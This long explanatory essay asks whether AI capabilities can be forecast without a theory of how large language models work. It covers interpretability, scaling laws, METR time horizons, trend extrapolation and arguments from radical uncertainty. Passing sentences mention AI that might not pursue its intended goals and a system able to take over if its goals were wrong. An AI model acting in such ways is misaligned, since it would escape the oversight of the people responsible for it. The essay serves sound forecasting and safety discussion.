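# Can AI capability be forecast when so little is known about how large models work?

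## What is being forecast, and what is not understood

AI capability forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do, and by what date. Capability means what a system can do under good conditions, with clear instructions and enough time and tools. How people use the system, and what effects follow, are separate questions. Forecasts in most branches of engineering rely on a theory of how the machine works. An aircraft designer, for example, can calculate the lift of a wing before anyone builds it. Nobody has a comparable theory of large AI models, and people who forecast AI disagree about how much that matters.

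### How developers make a large language model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such a model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. The input numbers stand for words or pieces of words. The network contains many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A modern model has billions of weights. Its output is a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next.

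Training starts from random weights, so the first predictions are worthless. Developers feed in text, much of it from the internet, and a program compares each prediction with the word that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word: about 0.7 if the model gave it one chance in two, about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The average penalty is the training loss. For every weight, the program then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the better direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule in one line:

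θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (one for each weight), and η sets the size of the step. Developers apply refined versions of this rule an enormous number of times.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematical problems or writing software, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that the company got the first results that convinced it that it could scale up the training of models that reason at length before they answer in mid-2023. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more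 than 100,000 graphics processors for GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September 2026.

No one writes instructions telling a large model how to translate French or find a bug. Engineers design the rules of training, and the behaviour emerges from them, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape of the branches.

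Simon and colleagues argue that large models are hard to understand because they are complex, not because developers lack access to them. They point out that developers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, and can record every weight and every intermediate value at every step. Few sciences start with their equations of motion already known. But the weights influence one another, the effects do not simply add up, and the outcome depends in subtle ways on settings such as the step size. Developers can also read the training text, yet nobody has found a simple description of its structure. Even a complete printout of the arithmetic behind a single answer would not explain how the model reached it.

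### Three kinds of ignorance

The remark that "nobody understands these models" can mean at least three things, and they do different damage to a forecast.

The claim that little is known about how large models work can mean that nobody can follow the computations inside a trained model. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts, and it has had some successes. Amodei describes how Anthropic's researchers traced the steps a Claude model takes when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activates an internal representation of Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. OpenAI went further with small models that it had forced to use very few connections. Its researchers isolated the handful of parts that decide whether a line of computer code should end in a single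 or a double quotation mark. Those parts did the job with the rest of the network removed, and the model failed without them. This explanation is complete, but it covers one simple behaviour in a model far smaller than the commercial ones. Anthropic had found some 30 million internal concepts in a mid-sized commercial model by April 2025, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more.

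Researchers also do not fully understand why training produces the abilities it does. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* described how two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, tried to teach a model to add. The model memorised the sums it saw and failed on new ones. Then they accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and found that the model had learned to add. Researchers call this late and sudden success grokking, and they had no agreed explanation for it. The success of very large models was also puzzling, because textbook statistics implies that a model with too many adjustable values will fit the quirks of its examples and do worse on new cases. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues found that, as certain models grew, their errors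 fell, rose and then fell again. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, argued that the second fall appears only because complexity is measured by counting weights, and that the older mathematics still holds if complexity is measured properly. Either way, the theory had not predicted that enormous models would work.

This second gap had not closed by 2026. Developers rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate training loss to model size, data and computing power. The loss falls roughly as a power of each, and the exponent determines how much it falls for a given increase. Researchers measure these exponents; Simon and colleagues report that no existing theory can robustly predict them from first principles in realistic settings. A forecaster who extends such a curve therefore relies on its past regularity, without a theory that could predict a departure from it.

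Finally, developers may not know what a finished model can already do. In 2024 Lauro Langosco of Cambridge told MIT Technology Review that nobody could say what GPT-5 would be able to do before it was trained and tested. Testing only partly answers the question. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard procedure, which wipes the model's working notes after every move, and 99.9% in a custom setup that let it keep them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The weights were the same both times. If a change in the surrounding software can move a score by 37 points, forecasters are unsure how capable a model is now as well as how quickly models will improve.

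### What the developers concede

Leading developers have admitted how little they understand about how their models work. At a summit in Geneva in 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had "certainly" not solved interpretability, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of June 2025. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called the situation essentially without precedent in the history of technology. That November, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that they still understood very little about how neural networks work.

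Developers continued to admit gaps in their understanding as the models improved. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that "AI is grown, more than designed", a line quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. The same month Evan Hubinger, who leads stress tests of model behaviour at Anthropic, warned that checking whether models pursue their intended goals was becoming really hard and would need new techniques, perhaps ones that look inside the model. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his warning alongside Altman's statement that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI's growing power. Altman's statement is about effects on society, and it would be true even if engineers could explain every weight.

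Researchers outside the AI companies also say that large models are poorly understood. Simon and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and research institutes, call present understanding "primitive", though they expect a theory to come. Their view matters because companies can profit from making their models seem mysterious. Tom's Hardware found the timing of Pachocki's essay a little suspect, since cheaper rivals were pressing OpenAI on price.

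Researchers still disagree about how large the gap is. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that neural networks are far easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as proof that networks jumble unrelated ideas, but Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed shape that both share. In 2023 Cammarata managed to interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 appeared to have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

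Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata's percentage and Hilton's can both be right, because Cammarata counts the neurons that a person can label in a small, old model, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation anyone can explain in the best current models. Labelling neurons is far from enough to predict what a model will do.

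### Scores, general ability and effects on the world

Forecasts of "AI progress" can be about quite different things, the narrowest of which is a test score. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor. A forecast of that score is easy to check once both sides have agreed on the test conditions, but it doesn't establish much. Business Standard reported that ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, cautioned that Astra's near-perfect result on that test was not proof of general intelligence, because the test worlds are closed and follow fixed rules.

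General ability is harder to define. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, but definitions vary, so it can be unclear whether it has been reached. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in his personal view the company had reached AGI. Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

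The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) thinks in *Broad Timelines* that AGI is still a useful concept even though its boundary is vague. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for entering the cloud, even if they may later disagree about when they entered it. In Ord's judgement, AI was already reaching this vague boundary by March 2026.

For planning, Ord prefers a threshold defined by effects on the world, namely transformative AI, which brings change on the scale of a civilisation. Ord's examples are a system that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, one that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and one that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These examples mix capabilities with effects. The power to take over is a capability, which a system might have without using it, whereas mass unemployment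 is an effect that also depends on what employers, customers and legislators do. A forecaster who is right about the capability can therefore still be wrong by many years about the effect.

Surveys of AI researchers add another threshold, high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The variety of thresholds helps explain why the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* includes using the same words to forecast very different things in its list of common errors.

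### Timelines and the trouble with a single year

In AI forecasting, a timeline is an estimate of when AI will cross some threshold, properly stated as a probability distribution over dates. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have crossed the threshold. The 80% interval is the span left after removing the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

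Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of early dates, has published such a distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord, the mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution is lopsided because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come almost arbitrarily late.

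Reducing this forecast to a single year misleads listeners and makes plans worse. Someone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, and will miss both the 10% chance of arrival within a year and the 10% chance of a wait beyond 25. If the named year passes without the arrival, the forecaster looks wrong, even if the forecast gave that outcome good odds. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. By these numbers, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

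Ord's own distribution is wider still. It covers the arrival of AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, with about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. In July 2026 Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the median had not moved, and that arrival within nine months was unlikely but impossible to rule out. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully say both that AI might transform the world very soon and that it will probably take more than a decade. Some public disagreements about timelines are between people who each mention only one of these claims.

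### Three views

A probability distribution over future capabilities is useful only if the probabilities mean something, and people disagree about whether they can without a theory of how large models work. Some hold that trends can be extrapolated without one, because performance has risen along fairly regular curves as developers added data and computing power, and one can extend a curve without knowing what causes it. They consider ignorance of a model's internals a serious problem for control but a much smaller one for prediction.

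Others reply that numerical forecasts are not warranted, because past regularity is weak evidence about a process that nobody can explain, especially when the thing being predicted has no agreed definition. They see this as a case of radical uncertainty, in which no meaningful probabilities can be assigned, so a forecast such as "50% by 2038" only appears to convey knowledge.

The remaining view is that forecasters should still give probabilities, but spread them over a wide range of dates. On this view, the evidence is too thin to fix a date, but good enough to make it unreasonable to be confident that transformative AI will, or won't, arrive in the coming decades, so plans have to allow for an early arrival as well as a late one.

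## The case for forecasting from trends without a theory

Forecasters who extend trends admit that they cannot fully explain them. They argue that a regular pattern can support good predictions long before anyone finds its cause, and they cite cases where this happened.

Johannes Kepler worked out the laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619 from tables of observations, without knowing what keeps a planet in its orbit. Astronomers used his laws for decades before Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687. Kepler predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi observed this from Paris. But planets keep moving as they did before, whereas AI forecasters have to predict the behaviour of models larger than any they have data on.

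Steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, and for a century their builders got more and more work out of each tonne of coal through trial and measurement. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out that any engine can extract only a limited amount of work from heat passing between two given temperatures. Someone who extended the trend in 1820 would not have known about this limit, but would still have been right for decades because engines were far below it.

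Moore's law is the closest parallel, because it describes what an industry achieves over time. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year. The law held for more than 50 years, according to the Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, although Moore changed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years. Chip engineers also understood transistors very well, but they had no theory of how fast they would improve them, and they helped the law come true by planning around it. Something similar may be happening in AI, where companies compete for the highest scores on the chart that forecasters most often extend.

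### A formula for training loss

The regularity in AI that most resembles Kepler's laws is the scaling law for training loss. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the training loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the amount of training text, counted in words and pieces of words. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word a person will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having too little text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers train many models of different sizes and choose the values of E, A, B, a and b that best fit the results.

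In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. They then trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. As their analysis had implied, it outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that had used about the same computing power but had four times as many weights and was trained on much less text.

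For the new model, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much text would take roughly a hundred times the computing power and lower the loss to about 1.81. The probability the model typically gives the true next word would rise from about 14% to about 16%.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts scaling laws among the inputs that have real predictive value, along with trends in computing power and investment. Language models largely drafted the report under human direction. But scaling laws contain no dates, and they don't show whether a lower loss brings any particular ability. A forecaster who wants a date needs a measure of ability that can be plotted against time.

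### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It rates the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs for it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

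p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 0.8. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

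The horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

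From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, since the old collection had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods.

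METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks mostly involve software and are tidier than real work. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

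The biggest problem is with the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once a model solves most of the 31, almost no tasks are left that could show its limit, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR insisting that the staff were serious when they called the measurement "extremely noisy".

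Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, so the chart gives little information about reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he puts the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours, about five times its 80% horizon.

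These are good reasons to distrust the level of the curve, but they matter less for its slope. If METR overstated every human time by the same factor, correcting the error would move every point on the chart down by the same distance and leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would affect the slope.

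In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their full title, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

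### From three hours to a working year

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months, it will reach H after T × log₂(H/H₀) months. The table starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and uses two doubling times: four months, which is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, and seven months, the long-run figure. Both rates come from 50% horizons, but METR finds that the 80% trend is very similar.

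| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

An error in the starting level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, each target would be 1.2 doublings further away, a delay of five to eight months. An error in the doubling time shifts later dates more than earlier ones. With a doubling time of seven months instead of four, the forecast date for tasks that take a working month is 17 months later, and the date for tasks that take a working year is 28 months later.

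A forecast for real work may have to start from a much lower level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A working month is 9.3 doublings from 16 minutes, the same number of doublings as from METR's figure to a working year. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If growth stayed that slow, it would hurt the forecast more than the low starting point would.

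Progress looks faster at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At that modest level of success, the length of task that agents could manage more than doubled in seven months, which is at least METR's long-run pace. Together, the two findings suggest that agents' ability to finish longer tasks occasionally was improving much faster than their ability to finish them reliably.

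The choice of target matters too. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo had thought that this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo now uses. The resulting median is mid-2028, a year earlier than the table gives for 2,000 hours. A steady trend cannot produce that date, so the forecast depends on doublings getting shorter, for instance because AI speeds up AI research. (METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.)

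### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead a trend line can be extended, using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For a series of past dates, they estimated the trend from earlier data alone, extended it and compared the forecast with the actual costs. They used no information about why any of the costs fell.

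Their basic model is a random walk with a drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. A shock is permanent, so a bad year moves the whole future path and later years do not make up for it. A forecaster who extends the trend can therefore go wrong in two ways: new shocks pile up, and the estimate of μ is itself a little off. Farmer and Lafond show that the average squared error grows in proportion to

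τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The second comes from the error in μ, which does a little more harm with each further year. With five years of data the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one.

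The actual errors grew in this way across more than 6,000 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. Their size also matched the prediction once Farmer and Lafond allowed for a tendency of good years to follow good years. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

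Farmer and Lafond's results support extrapolation, as long as the forecaster gives a range that widens further into the future. For solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, their method gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. They contrast this with expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which for several decades were too low by roughly a factor of three.

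Knowing more about causes does not necessarily improve a forecast much. One popular explanation of falling costs is that manufacturers learn by producing, so cost should depend on how much they have made, not on the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts based on cumulative production with forecasts based on time alone. In the great majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

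An AI forecast becomes fragile when it reaches further ahead than the data reach back, because the second term of the formula then exceeds the first. METR's record starts in 2019, so a forecast for 2029 based on all of it still looks ahead by less time than the data cover, which makes it safer. The faster trend since 2024 has little more than two years of data, so a three-year forecast from that trend already reaches too far.

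The study is less reassuring for AI in other ways. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the middle of a trend cannot know whether that technology will end up among those excluded. They also found that the faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress was. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies in the study, fell by a factor of about 2.3 each year. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Costs and task lengths are different measures, but if the pattern carries over, AI forecasts need wider ranges than those for almost any technology in the study.

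### If large language models stop improving

Many sceptics expect the trend to fail because they think large language models are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Marcus think AGI will need a different approach. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that extrapolation may work even if they are right.

Alexander first estimates how long a new approach would take to arrive, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years should be expected to last about T more. One way to quantify this is to set the chance of waiting longer than t years at T/(T + t). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The median wait for an equally important advance is then nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within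 three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. So even someone sure that language models are a dead end should take an early date seriously. Alexander regards these waits as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers has grown so much.

Alexander argues that a new approach could become useful sooner than the transformer did. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up. Because the data centres now exist, he argues, developers could train a promising new system at full size almost at once.

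Alexander also argues that the trend would survive if the current method stopped working. Developers have little reason to gamble on a new method while the old one still turns computing power into better results. If it stopped doing so, they would try the many existing proposals, and after a few months of confusion progress would resume from where it had left off, at the same rate. If so, a forecaster could extend the trend without knowing which method would sustain it.

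The first argument is sound, but it shows only that a long delay is uncertain, not that it is unlikely. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance like the transformer, and more than 48 years for one like deep learning. The second argument has some evidence. METR's horizons kept growing when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, and they may have grown faster afterwards. But those models were still language models, so the change was much smaller than the one LeCun has in mind. Alexander gives no comparable evidence that a replacement for language models would start at their level and improve at their pace.

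### When the cause is unknown, so is the end

Critics can also object that forecasters who do not know what causes a trend will not foresee its end. Marcus points out that METR's chart does not show how developers made the gains, and he attributes much of the recent progress to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. If he is right, forecasters who credit larger models are tracking the wrong cause.

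Critics are right that no one can tell from the curve alone whether growth will level off, because growth that eventually does so looks exponential in its early stages. METR considered fitting a curve with a ceiling but decided against it because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

A forecaster can allow for a break in a trend without knowing what will cause it. Several of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied went through sudden changes of trend, and the forecast errors they measured include the effects of those changes. AI's history is too short to show how often its trends break, but suppose, for illustration, that they broke in one year out of ten. A trend would then have a 73% chance of lasting another three years and a 35% chance of lasting another ten, which is a reason to trust a forecast more for the next few years than for later ones.

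A theory might not have given better warning of when the trend would end. A forecaster who trusted textbook statistics over the trend would have expected very large models to fail, and so would have wrongly predicted its end. Forecasters can also estimate the limits on spending, chips and training text separately, even if they cannot explain a model's internals.

Trends are equally poor at predicting when AI will first be able to do a task. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but not for tasks it cannot do at all, which have no record of improvement to extend. Erdil's example is a table of important AI capabilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, the abilities that forecasters were tracking nine years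 later.

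## The case that numerical forecasts are not warranted

A forecaster who had put a probability on every entry in Ng's table would have made precise estimates about the wrong things. Some critics think long-range AI forecasts usually have this problem. They argue that if nobody can list the possibilities that will matter, forecasters who give numbers are claiming knowledge they don't have.

About a century ago, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. John Maynard Keynes wrote of matters on which "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". *Knightian Uncertainty*, a paper on Harvard Law School's website, quotes both and gives the example that people may know an action could have any of five bad results without knowing how likely each one is. The paper maintains that such uncertainty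 is real and may apply to AI, though many economists deny that it exists.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument of this kind about AI in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (March 2023), drawing on the history of technology. He argued that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of what they would lead to, including the scientific revolution and, much later, the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. Nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw its consequences either. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but no one is good at predicting even the medium term. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity.

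Cowen also suspects that long chains of reasoning about the future mislead the people who construct them. It is much easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how the many parts of a working future would fit together. So the longer people reason from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become, even if they have learned nothing new. AI timelines could be biased in a similar way. It takes only a few sentences to describe AI taking over AI research and speeding it up, but the small obstacles that might slow that research down are hard to list in advance.

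Cowen thinks AI is important. His 2023 essay calls it a transformational advance, and in 2025 he co-wrote an essay titled *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (Cowen and Balwit 2025). He is agnostic about its consequences, and his historical examples also concern consequences. An observer in the 1450s could not have foreseen the wars of religion, but could reasonably have predicted that books would become cheaper and more plentiful. Cowen's examples are therefore much stronger evidence against forecasts of AI's effects on society than against forecasts of its capabilities.

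### What would justify a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction as an academic exercise, but argue that a forecaster who wants to influence policy must be able to justify the number to a sceptic. They hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They can see only three ways to justify such an estimate: point to similar cases in the past, use a trustworthy model of the process, or show a record of good forecasts.

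Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from a reference class, a group of comparable drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the group they choose. It is harder to forecast whether a country will leave the euro, because none had ever done so, but a forecaster can still use other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties as a reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

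A good model of how an event happens can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Physics then gives a rough idea of how much energy it would take to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some forecasters have assumed that AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain, and then made further assumptions about how many that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. Ignorance of how large models work directly weakens such forecasts, because a theory connecting training to abilities is the kind of model that forecasters lack.

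Forecasts then depend on the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

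In practice, past scores cannot show which forecaster is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second forecaster might put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and even on those events the two forecasters' scores differ very little. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the same penalty as language model training, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), it would take around a trillion.

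### How much of this applies to dates

This last problem affects timelines less than extinction forecasts, because timelines rarely involve tiny probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events that really have a 5% chance. About five will happen instead of 20, and the error will be obvious. The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied also provide a reference class of sorts for trends in technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because a forecaster can build a relevant track record on them.

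Narayanan and Kapoor question what the milestones in AI forecasts mean in practice. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the site had defined matching human intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

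A forecaster's record on near-term milestones may also be a poor guide to their skill at longer range. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that people who answer short-range questions learn to expect little change, which usually works over a year but may fail badly over twenty. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, it will take 50 years on average to happen. Until then, someone who always says "almost zero" will have a better record than someone who says 2%.

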